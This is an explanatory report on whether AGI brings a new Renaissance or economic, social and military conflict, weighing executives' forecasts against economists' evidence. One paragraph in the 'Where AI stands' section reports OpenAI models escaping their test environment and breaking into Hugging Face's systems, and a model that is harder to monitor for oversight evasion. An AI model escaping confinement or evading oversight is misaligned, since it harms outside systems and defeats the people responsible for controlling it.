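# After artificial general intelligence: a new Renaissance, or economic, social and international conflict

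## What the question asks and what each outcome would look like

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people do. A handful of companies are spending heavily to build it. Forecasts of what would follow range from a golden age of science and health to mass loss of livelihoods, dictatorship and war. Several of the most quoted forecasts, both hopeful and grim, come from the heads of those companies.

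The phrase "new renaissance" comes from Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and was its chief executive until August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. He used it in a Fortune interview published in February 2026, *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma*, when his host asked for his boldest prediction. "Done right", he said, AI would bring a new golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years: "That's what I hope, a kind of new renaissance." He expected medicine fitted to the individual patient, new materials, and some mix of fusion, solar power and better batteries to solve the energy crisis. He said "radical abundance" and journeys to the stars would follow.

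Lichtenberg (2026) wrote up the interview for the same magazine on the same day, in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*, but the article's forecast differs from the one Hassabis gave. It omits his qualifiers "done right" and "that's what I hope", and adds a "turbulent transition" and a decade or more of "shakeout", words he doesn't use in the published transcript. He did say there that he worries a lot about people using AI for harm and about the technical risks of increasingly autonomous systems. But he described no upheaval before the golden era, and most of the argument is about that upheaval.

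Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Governments usually treat economic growth as fragile and expect to lose a little of it whenever they tax it to help the poor. Amodei suspected that AI could make growth very fast and very robust while also replacing human thinking more broadly than any earlier machine. The economy might then end up "stuck on the hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", which might be very hard to change.

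Amodei and Hassabis debated what comes after AGI on stage that January, in an exchange transcribed by Gee (2026), and they agree on a good deal. Both expect enormous medical gains. Hassabis also told the *Wall Street Journal* in the autumn that the public is wholly unprepared for how AGI may change the distribution of wealth, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. Neither doubts the technology's power, but they emphasize different dangers and benefits.

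### The terms

AGI has no agreed definition, and the choice of definition can move its date by years. OpenAI defines it as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026). Hassabis sets a much higher bar. His test, as 程 describes it, is to give an AI only the science known before 1901 and see whether it works out, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Doing nearly all cognitive tasks at a skilled person's level is a lower bar, and a more useful one for a question about livelihoods and war, because AI could replace workers such as accountants without being able to match Einstein's discoveries.

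Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or human organisation. Amodei soon expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which partly fits this definition. He imagines 100 million of these geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy and another 10 million on weapons research.

The labour share is the part of a country's income that goes to people for their work, as opposed to the owners of capital and land. Total pay is the labour share multiplied by national income, so a country can get richer while its workers don't. Suppose workers receive 60 of every 100 units of income. AI then triples income to 300, and the labour share falls from 60% to 20%. Workers as a group still receive 60, and if the share fell any further with income at 300, they would be poorer than before. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, a paper on what AGI would mean for policymakers,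 predicts changes in both income and the labour share, with unprecedented gains in productivity and a diminishing role for labour.

Whether total pay rises or falls depends largely on whether machines replace workers (substitutes) or make their work more valuable (complements). Most machines do both, for different people. Software that drafts contracts complements the senior lawyer, who can now take on more clients, and replaces the junior who used to do the drafting. Earlier machines took over particular skills, and people moved to work the machines couldn't do. Amodei fears that a machine able to think in general would leave far less work for people to move to, though he calls this only "a decent possibility".

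### The transition and what comes after it

The transition is the period in which AI goes from helping with most work to being able to do most of it, while institutions adjust or fail to. Hassabis's predictions suggest it could last roughly seven to thirteen years, which is long enough for a depression or a war. By October 2026 he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). His renaissance, counted from February 2026, would fall between 2036 and 2041. The estimate is unreliable because he made the two predictions eight months apart and did not combine them himself.

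A society's needs in those years differ from its needs afterwards. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company policy text with the same title as Amodei's essay, uses unemployment on an unprecedented scale as the dividing line. Below that level, it proposes expanded unemployment insurance, help for the worst-hit sectors and relief for basic needs, all of which assume that people will find work again. Above it, the task becomes permanently replacing the income of a large part of the workforce, perhaps through a basic income or shares in companies, and Anthropic admits it is less certain how to do this.

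A violent transition can lead to a good outcome, as in Western Europe after 1945, and a calm one can lead to a bad outcome, though this possibility gets less attention. In July 2025 David Duvenaud, who holds a chair at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, ran a workshop with colleagues that focused only on the settled state after the transition. The institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* summarises the talks. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, argued that technological competition sometimes pushes states to cut the protections they give their own citizens. Liam Patell responded, using evolutionary game theory (the mathematics of which strategies survive and spread), that citizens' welfare can hold up under some conditions, such as when only two states compete.

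Duvenaud concluded that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which AGI arrives and human interests are respected. This is one researcher's judgement after a day of mostly very short talks, and he wished afterwards that the organisers had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses. But the hopeful side does have this gap, as Cave (2026) concedes in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for a forum that Google DeepMind set up. Cave writes that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people have to decide which transformations they want.

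The two periods can't be fully separated, because whoever holds power at the end of the transition will shape what follows. A good outcome also won't make up for everyone's losses. Someone who loses a career at fifty in 2030 will be between 56 and 61 when Hassabis's golden era is predicted to arrive, with most of their working life already over.

### How anyone would recognise each outcome

Advocates of a new Renaissance mean a future of rapid discovery, better health and wide prosperity in which people remain free and in charge. Severe conflict means that humanity survives but suffers lasting loss of livelihoods, violent or authoritarian breakdown within countries, or war between them. Extinction, or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, is an existential catastrophe and a separate matter. Four measurements would help considerably in distinguishing a Renaissance from severe conflict.

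| Sign | In a new Renaissance | In severe conflict | What the number can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median real income: what the person in the middle receives, after inflation | Rises for years in most countries, rich and poor | Falls, or stalls for a decade while output grows | Dependence on payments that someone else can stop |
| Life expectancy | Rises faster than before | Falls for several years running | New medicines that patients are still waiting for |
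| Political rights | Voters can still remove governments, and courts can still overrule them | Rulers cancel elections or ignore the results | Real control passing to whoever runs the AI |
| Deaths in war and civil violence | Stay at or below recent levels | Jump, through war between major states or civil war in countries long at peace | A police state too strong for anyone to fight |

Economic output is a poor sign of which outcome has occurred, since Hassabis and Amodei both predict a great deal of it, and the number of discoveries is a poor sign too. Median income matters because average income can rise sharply when only a few people's incomes do, while the person in the middle gains nothing.

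These signs also appear at different speeds. War deaths show up within weeks, but life expectancy changes slowly. Amodei estimates that a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulators, so a cure that AI finds in 2030 might barely affect death statistics before 2038. Anyone checking in the early 2030s would therefore see the damage of a bad transition well before the main benefit of a good one, and could easily judge the outcome too early.

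The four tests in the table don't measure meaning, purpose and agency, which Amodei thinks people need even more than income. A country of well-fed, long-lived, peaceful and idle voters would pass all four. Amodei is optimistic on this point because people still devote their lives to chess, though machines play it better.

The four signs need not move together, and mixed outcomes may be more likely than pure ones. A government could use AI to cure cancer and also to read every citizen's messages. Income and life expectancy would rise and few people would die by violence, but political rights would vanish. Amodei's version of this danger includes a fully automated drone army, which would carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. The original Renaissance was hardly an age of liberty or peace either. In a conversation with Manyika for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences,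 Hassabis said he admired its polymaths, including Leonardo da Vinci, who worked as a military engineer for Cesare Borgia.

Outcomes can also differ by country. One state may own the datacentres and tax them, while another loses the office work it used to sell abroad and has no datacentres to tax. Amodei's remedy would deliberately create some of this unevenness, at least for a while, because democracies would share advanced chips within a coalition and deny them to adversaries, hoping the rest of the world eventually joins. A world average would hide these differences, so the signs have to be read country by country, taking each country's population into account.

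### Where AI stands in December 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Astra works directly inside other software and can lay out a circuit board, build a 3D city or draft a tax return from a wage form. It also helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. AI models write most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Amodei, and four years earlier they could barely write one coherent line.

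Others say the claim is premature. Brockman himself called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", which Siegler (2026) took in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* as a sign that AGI is now a marketing term. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said it was too early to declare AGI, though he and his fellow directors of the new institute expect the remaining gaps to close soon. Control of AI models is lagging behind their abilities. In July, OpenAI models under test escaped the environment they were confined to and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also concedes that Astra is harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow its releases without pausing them, an idea Legg thought "worth considering".

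### Where the views part

In a July 2026 essay, covered by Hindustan Times' *'Future is not yet written'* (2026), Hassabis wrote that AGI was close and its outcome still open. Many people on every side of the debate would agree, but they disagree on five narrower points.

1. Speed. Amodei thinks AI can go from an amusing toy to a country of geniuses in the several years Congress may need to pass a law. Others expect diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms, states and households, to take decades whatever the laboratories achieve.
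2. Wages. If AI mostly complements people, pay rises with output. If it substitutes for nearly all of them, the labour share sinks, and the only question is whether growth outruns the fall.
3. Sharing. Fast growth gives governments plenty to tax. Whether they would tax it, and whether any of the money would cross a border, is a question about power.
4. War. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines of the Second World War. A state that believes this has a reason to act before it falls behind. Whether nuclear weapons, trade and plain caution would hold it back is much disputed.
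5. Reversibility. Some mistakes can wait for the next election. Others can't, and Amodei's word "stuck" is a claim that extreme inequality may be one of them.

The five are not equally important. Slow change would make each of the others easier to handle, because workers would have time to retrain, parliaments to legislate and rival states to bargain. Reversibility determines how much lasting harm would come from getting the rest wrong. For example, a country that taxes its AI companies too lightly in 2031 can tax them properly in 2035 if its voters still have some power over the people who own the machines.

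## The case for a new Renaissance

People who expect a new Renaissance usually begin with the shortage of researchers. Few people are very good at science, they take decades to train, and most of the world's problems get only a little of their time. They expect AGI to end that shortage. Hassabis has thought so since at least 2010, when he pitched DeepMind to a few investors with a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use it to "solve everything else". He recalled in a conversation at Stanford that the pitch left people confused (McDowell, 2026).

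The full argument goes like this:

1. Research labour becomes cheap. A trained AI can run in as many copies as there are chips for, and the copies don't sleep.
2. Discovery speeds up. Some discoveries, such as a better microscope or a better AI, also make the next ones easier.
3. The discoveries make health care, energy and goods cheaper.
4. People need less money to live well, so they can work less and do more of what they like.

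Hassabis and Manyika (2024) called the feedback between discoveries a "virtuous cycle", and some optimists add that abundance would give states less to fight over. But AI could produce many publishable proofs without lowering rents or hospital bills. The evidence that research labour is getting cheaper is much stronger than the evidence for any of the benefits expected to follow.

Most of the people making this case would profit if investors and governments believed it. Hassabis now chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and James Manyika is one of Google's presidents, according to Constantin. Stephen Cave, a Cambridge academic, published his essay on utopianism with Google's DeepMind Institute, whose essays don't represent Google's official view. Amodei admitted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his long essay of October 2024, that AI companies praising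 AI can "come off like propagandists", and gave this as one reason he usually writes about the risks. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they do make Amodei's list of things AI can't speed up more informative than his list of diseases it might cure.

### A century of biology in ten years

*Machines of Loving Grace* is two years old but probably still the most detailed version of the optimists' case. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, carry out tasks that take weeks, and direct laboratory equipment. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls these copies a "country of geniuses", and they would be well beyond AGI as this report defines it. In 2024 he thought powerful AI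 could arrive as early as 2026. In June 2026 he estimated that it was a year or two away, if AI keeps improving with computing power as it has for a decade.

Amodei thinks such a country would speed things up but would not transform the world in days, because building a machine or growing a cell takes time. He finds it equally implausible that extra intelligence would add almost nothing. He wants to know the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much faster a task would go if whoever is working on it were cleverer. For comparison, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring pilots, so its marginal return to pilots is zero. Economists have taken up the question, and Benjamin Jones, of Northwestern University's Kellogg School, opens a paper on AI with Amodei's statement of it.

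Amodei names five things that would hold back even a country of geniuses.

| Limit | Example | What AI might do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace | Replace some animal experiments with tests in a dish |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them | Help build a bigger accelerator sooner |
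| Intrinsic complexity | In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially | Very little |
| Constraints from humans | Trial rules, habits, the behaviour of governments | Help to run trials better, or to set up places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei thinks biology could still advance quickly. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people more than once, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Since many of these discoveries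 don't depend on one another, AI biologists could pursue hundreds at once. Amodei guesses that discoveries would come at least ten times as often, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

The history of CRISPR only partly supports him. A cleverer reader of the literature might well have had the idea years earlier. But researchers published the editing method in 2012, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023, so patients waited 11 years after the main intellectual work was done.

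Amodei's forecasts for those 5 to 10 years include prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious disease, prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most mental illness, 95% less cancer and a human lifespan of 150. He acknowledges that he used no rigorous method to make the list, and some of the forecasts go beyond what his own premise supports. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years.

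The lifespan forecast is weaker still. He calls a doubling "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. But most of the early deaths that medicine prevented were of children, as he acknowledges, and saving children doesn't slow ageing. He also points out that a doubled lifespan might be impossible to confirm within the decade, even if new drugs made it possible.

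Amodei is less confident about poor countries. In what he calls a "dream scenario", their economies grow by 20% a year, with half of that growth coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. Output per person in sub-Saharan Africa, now about $2,000, would reach roughly $12,400 after ten years, near China's current level. He gives a range of five to ten years for this, but output per person would be only about $5,000 after five years, and population growth would lower both figures.

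### Hassabis and Cave

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis makes a larger claim with less support. He puts AI's impact at "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed", which taken literally means a hundred times as much change per year. He repeats his hopes for medicine, energy and materials, and thinks resources might even stop limiting human progress. He doesn't estimate the effect on any particular disease or industry, or explain how a discovery becomes a cheap product.

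Much of the essay is about risks and open questions. Hassabis wants the United States to set up a standards body that would test the most advanced models up to 30 days before release and could coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) opens with this proposal. He is confident that people can deal with the technical risks, but only if they give themselves enough time, which he thinks they aren't doing now. He also leaves open which economic model would suit a world of plenty and where people would find meaning in it, and says technologists shouldn't settle these questions alone. The essay is good evidence of what a well-informed insider hopes for, but it adds little to Amodei's reasons for expecting that outcome.

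Cave, writing in September 2026, asks which future we should want. He proposes a pragmatic utopianism "of humility and hope", drawing lessons from the twentieth century, when several governments killed millions of people in pursuit of a perfect society. In his proposal, AGI would help establish the conditions for human flourishing. That is a more modest promise than a golden age, and easier to defend. Cheap medicine and cheap power are examples of such conditions, and people can use them even if they disagree about how to live.

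### What AI did for science in 2026

AI's results this year show that research labour is already getting cheap, at least for desk research. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The three withdrawn manuscripts had a sign error. OpenAI had set the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. That is a success rate of about 9%, on more research problems than any mathematics department could attempt.

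A bigger result followed later in October, when OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof solves half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list of open questions in mathematics. In November mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers.

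Results in theoretical physics look similar. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. Astra got 49 of the final answers right, for less than $3 each on average. The graders had first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors. The calculations were well defined, though, and deciding what is worth calculating is a large part of a physicist's job.

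Hurricane forecasting is the most useful of these tests for the rest of the argument, because people outside research already benefit. AFP (2026) reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that Google DeepMind's model now makes three-day forecasts about as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The extra day is valuable for evacuating a coast. It is also perhaps slightly more than Amodei expected, since weather is chaotic and he thought even very powerful AI would predict chaotic systems only marginally further ahead.

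Weather forecasting suits AI unusually well. Agencies have decades of measurements to learn from, and within days everyone can see whether a forecast was right. Mathematics suits it even better, because a proof is finished as soon as someone has checked it. Medicine has neither advantage, and new drugs have to be tested on people.

### A drug that takes ten years

In a hypothetical ten-year drug programme, finding and designing the molecule takes 2.5 years, and trials and approval take 7.5, the midpoint of Amodei's estimate of seven to eight. If AI made the first stage ten times faster, it would take three months. The whole programme would then take 7.75 years, a saving of less than a quarter.

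If designing a drug takes *D* years, trials and approval take *R* years, and AI speeds up design *k* times, the programme takes *D*/*k* + *R* years. The total never drops below *R*, however large *k* gets. If *R* is 7.5 years, patients would still wait 7.5 years even if AI designed the molecule instantly.

Most drug candidates fail, so the time for several attempts in a row matters more than the time for one.

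| | Design (years) | Trials and approval (years) | One attempt (years) | Three attempts in a row (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| Design ten times faster | 0.25 | 7.5 | 7.75 | 23.25 |
| Design ten times faster, trials twice as fast | 0.25 | 3.75 | 4 | 12 |
| Design ten times faster, trials in one year | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 3.75 |

Amodei's compressed century depends on something close to the bottom row. In 2024 he assumed about a year per drug and "a few tries", which fits easily into 5 to 10 years. At the usual pace of trials, a single attempt would take most of that time.

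He has a decent reason to think trials could shrink. He argues that much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and it takes a huge study to tell an effect that small from chance. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months.

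Trials with fewer patients aren't always faster, however. COVID was spreading so quickly that researchers could soon see who caught it. But a trial of a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's may have to follow healthy people for ten years to see whether they stay healthy. To shorten such trials, Amodei's June 2026 proposals would have regulators accept surrogate endpoints, which are measurements, such as the level of a protein in the blood, that stand in for the illness itself. Surrogates can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that reliably suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a trial showed that the drugs were killing people. Amodei's other proposals, such as using AI to predict whether a drug is toxic and so avoid some animal tests, carry less of this risk.

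The waiting time delays the benefits without cancelling them. If AI designs ten times as many good drugs, and hospitals can test them at the same time, then ten times as many good drugs reach patients after the same 7.75 years. But the trials need enough volunteers, doctors and inspectors. Amodei warns that without reform AI will "simply jam or overload" the system, so his compressed century depends heavily on staffing at the Food and Drug Administration.

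Energy has the same problem. An AI might design a better reactor in an afternoon, but a construction company would still need years to build it. Amodei himself says that regulation and misplaced fear have held back nuclear power, even though the technology works well. Things that software can produce, such as tax returns and translations, can get cheap almost at once. Houses, power stations and hospital beds will take much longer, and most people spend more on them.

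### What stays scarce

Even if all the discoveries arrive, some things will stay scarce. The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal makes this argument in *The Mirage of Abundance*. Land is the obvious example. Suppose a household spends 70 of every 100 units of income on things machines can make and 30 on rent. Machines then cut the price of everything except housing by 90%. The household has 63 units left over, but so do its neighbours, and the number of houses near the park hasn't changed. They bid against each other for those houses, and much of the gain goes to landowners. Cheap building and fast trains would help with housing in general, but they wouldn't make houses near the park less scarce.

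Status is scarce by definition, since only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth. If a machine could make any object for nothing, owning objects would impress nobody, and people who wanted to stand out would look for something the machine couldn't make. Another person's time is a likely choice. The economist Alex Imas gives an example in MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?*: Starbucks tried running its cafés with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive credits handwritten notes on cups, among other things. One coffee chain is weak evidence, but it suggests that people will pay for human company even when a machine could make their coffee.

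Plenty can also create new shortages. The economist Herbert Simon observed that an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, extends the point to privacy, which became scarce when the internet made it easy to learn about people. In an essay for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Brink Lindsey argues that people already have too much stuff and stimulation in many parts of life, which harms their physical and mental health. AI that makes entertainment almost free would presumably add to this excess.

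These objections rule out a literal end to scarcity, and Hassabis's talk of resources no longer being the limit is too strong. But the optimists' case is strongest on health, where one person's gain usually isn't another's loss. Someone cured of cancer is no worse off because the neighbours have been cured too, and would probably think the cure worth living further from a park.

### Purpose without paid work

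The last part of the argument is free time, which some people doubt they would enjoy. Amodei replied in 2024 that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He spends plenty of time on video games and swimming, which have no economic value, and believes that meaning comes mostly from relationships. He thought the harder problem was how people would support themselves once AI could do nearly everything better and more cheaply, and guessed that a basic income would be only a small part of the answer.

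The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the worry further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem and asks what would be left for people to do. In the shallow version of the problem, people lose their jobs but can still cook, exercise and bring up their children. In the deep version, technology does those things better too. A pill gives the benefits of exercise, and a robot is a more patient parent. Almost any effort made for a result then becomes pointless, including most of what people now do on their days off.

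Bostrom doesn't think this makes life worthless. He points to pleasure, rich experience, and activities people do for their own sake. People can also set themselves artificial goals, as a golfer does by agreeing not to carry the ball to the hole. Some purposes, such as keeping a promise or honouring a tradition, depend on other people, so a machine can't simply take them over. He told The Independent that he hoped to make people more broad-minded about what they might ultimately want.

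There are several ways to answer Bostrom. The economist Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk he gave at Google DeepMind in July, compared the change to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace it plank by plank. He sees AI's progress as continuous, with no single moment when AGI arrives. If he is right, people will lose old purposes and find new ones over many years, rather than wake up one morning in Bostrom's solved world. That is comforting mainly if the change is slow. Spencer (2026), in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, compares mainstream economists with "post-work" writers and shows that each group's ideas about what work does to people shape its hopes for technology. Work means very different things to a surgeon and to someone packing boxes at night, so an end to paid work would be a loss for some people and a release for others.

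Mathematicians are among the first to find out what it is like to compete with AI in their own field. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that AI companies were harming mathematics by pushing to solve famous ones as a benchmark, because the real goal is understanding. Amodei could take some encouragement from this, since people can still understand a proof that a machine found. But the signatories plainly mind what the companies are doing. Amodei likes to cite chess players, but they want to beat each other, whereas many mathematicians want to discover something that nobody knew, and AI can take that away by getting there first.

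Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, makes the more basic objection that even the optimistic visions leave little room for people to decide their own future. Someone who builds AI at one of the big laboratories told her that humanity would end up permanently under the rule of a hopefully benevolent AI. He didn't prefer this, but he saw no alternative and thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo's impression that many people in San Francisco agree with him is limited evidence, because she had lived there for only three weeks when she wrote this. But the outcome he described would not be a new Renaissance, however long and healthy people's lives were, because people would no longer be in charge. Amodei and Hassabis both want people to decide for themselves how to live after AGI, which requires AI systems that still take orders from people.

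## The case that change will be slow enough to absorb

A third group of forecasters expects neither a new Renaissance nor severe conflict any time soon, because a technology changes a society only as fast as people put it to use. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published through the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can stay in control of without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough. They call electricity and the internet normal too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is trivial.

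If change is slow, retirements alone can absorb much of it. Suppose careers in an occupation last 40 years and workers are evenly spread in age. One in forty retires each year, so employers could stop hiring and shrink the occupation by a quarter in ten years without dismissing anyone. If AI made the same quarter redundant in two years, retirements would cover 5% of the workforce and employers would dismiss another 20% of it.

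### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor split the rise of a technology into stages, which Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates with law firms. Training a new language model is invention. Building a legal research tool on top of it is innovation, or application. Persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think generative AI has barely begun to diffuse.

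Different constraints slow invention, product development and adoption. Inventors have to run experiments. Companies have to make their products reliable, and a model's test scores are a poor guide to reliability, according to Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference. A tool that finds the right precedent 19 times out of 20 would score very well, but a lawyer who has to check every citation might save little time. Adoption is slower still, because staff have to learn new habits and managers have to reorganise the work. In fields where mistakes can kill, many organisations still rely on decades-old statistical tools, according to Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the essay.

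People who expect slow change often cite radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the forecast. Because Mayo adopted AI eagerly, its experience is better evidence that AI can complement a profession than that hospitals are slow to adopt it.

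The two authors restated their position in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, and plan a book for 2027. The guide says that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. It doesn't assume that AI will stop improving, and says the point would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology. As an example of how much harder it is to predict social effects than technical progress, they cite Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of what 2026 would look like. He was very accurate about the technology but, as he has conceded, mostly wrong about its effects on society.

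Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who accepts this chain from capability to deployment to impact already accepts their thesis, which they consider a very weak claim. But someone could accept every link and still expect the whole process to take five years, so the forecast of decades needs separate evidence. They also write that the limits outside AI "are (and should be)" there, which combines a prediction with a recommendation. For example, a rule that a doctor must sign every prescription slows AI only as long as legislators keep it.

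### Acemoglu's small number

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated how much AI would add to productivity in ten years. He published the final version as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). If AI works by making particular tasks cheaper, then the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of economic activity in the affected tasks multiplied by the average cost saving on them. Acemoglu estimated the share in two steps, so there are three numbers to multiply:

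0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

The estimated gain in total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, is 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. All three inputs to the estimate come from research on early AI systems.

| Input | Value in 2024 | Where it came from | What has changed since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could help with | 20% | A 2023 study of what language models could speed up | AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day |
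| Share of those worth handing over within ten years | 23% | A study of what computer vision costs | AI does some expert calculations for a few dollars |
| Cost saving per task | 14.4% | Trials in which early chatbots saved 27% of labour costs, which are a little over half of all costs | Agents do some tasks with no human help, so the saving can approach the whole labour cost |

The estimate is therefore out of date, but updating it doesn't automatically produce a boom. Doubling every input gives a gain of 5.3%, which is eight times Acemoglu's figure but still only about half a percentage point a year. Growth of 4% a year from AI alone would require all three inputs to be roughly 80%, and the formula is reliable only for small changes. Because the inputs are multiplied together, a low value for any of them holds down the total, and slow adoption keeps the second input low.

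The more serious objection is that Acemoglu left out AI's effect on research. *contra acemoglu on ai*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that greater use of computing in research could double the rate of productivity growth, and that a paper that claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy can't dismiss this possibility in a sentence. That seems right, given what AI did in mathematics this year, although the delays in testing drugs and building power stations apply here too.

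The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti give another reason why gains might appear late. When automation is gradual, a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same. If a translation costs $100 either way on the day of the switch, the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine gets cheaper each year. Poor productivity figures in the first years of adoption are therefore weak evidence about productivity in later years.

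### Who uses AI in 2026

The adoption figures for 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fairly well. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16% of US employees used AI daily in the third quarter and 53% used it at least a few times a year. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that share was flat.

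The profit figure is the most striking of these but probably the least informative. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs with AI, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged. Gallup's numbers are more informative. Fewer than a third of the people who use AI at work do so every day, and someone who opens a chatbot a few times a year has hardly changed how they work.

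Individuals have adopted AI much faster than organisations have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, less than three years after its release. It could spread quickly because anyone can start using a chatbot in a minute without asking a manager. Even so, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians published in the newsletter How to Think About Technology, describes people as taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

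### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest evidence that change will be fast comes from inside the AI companies. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

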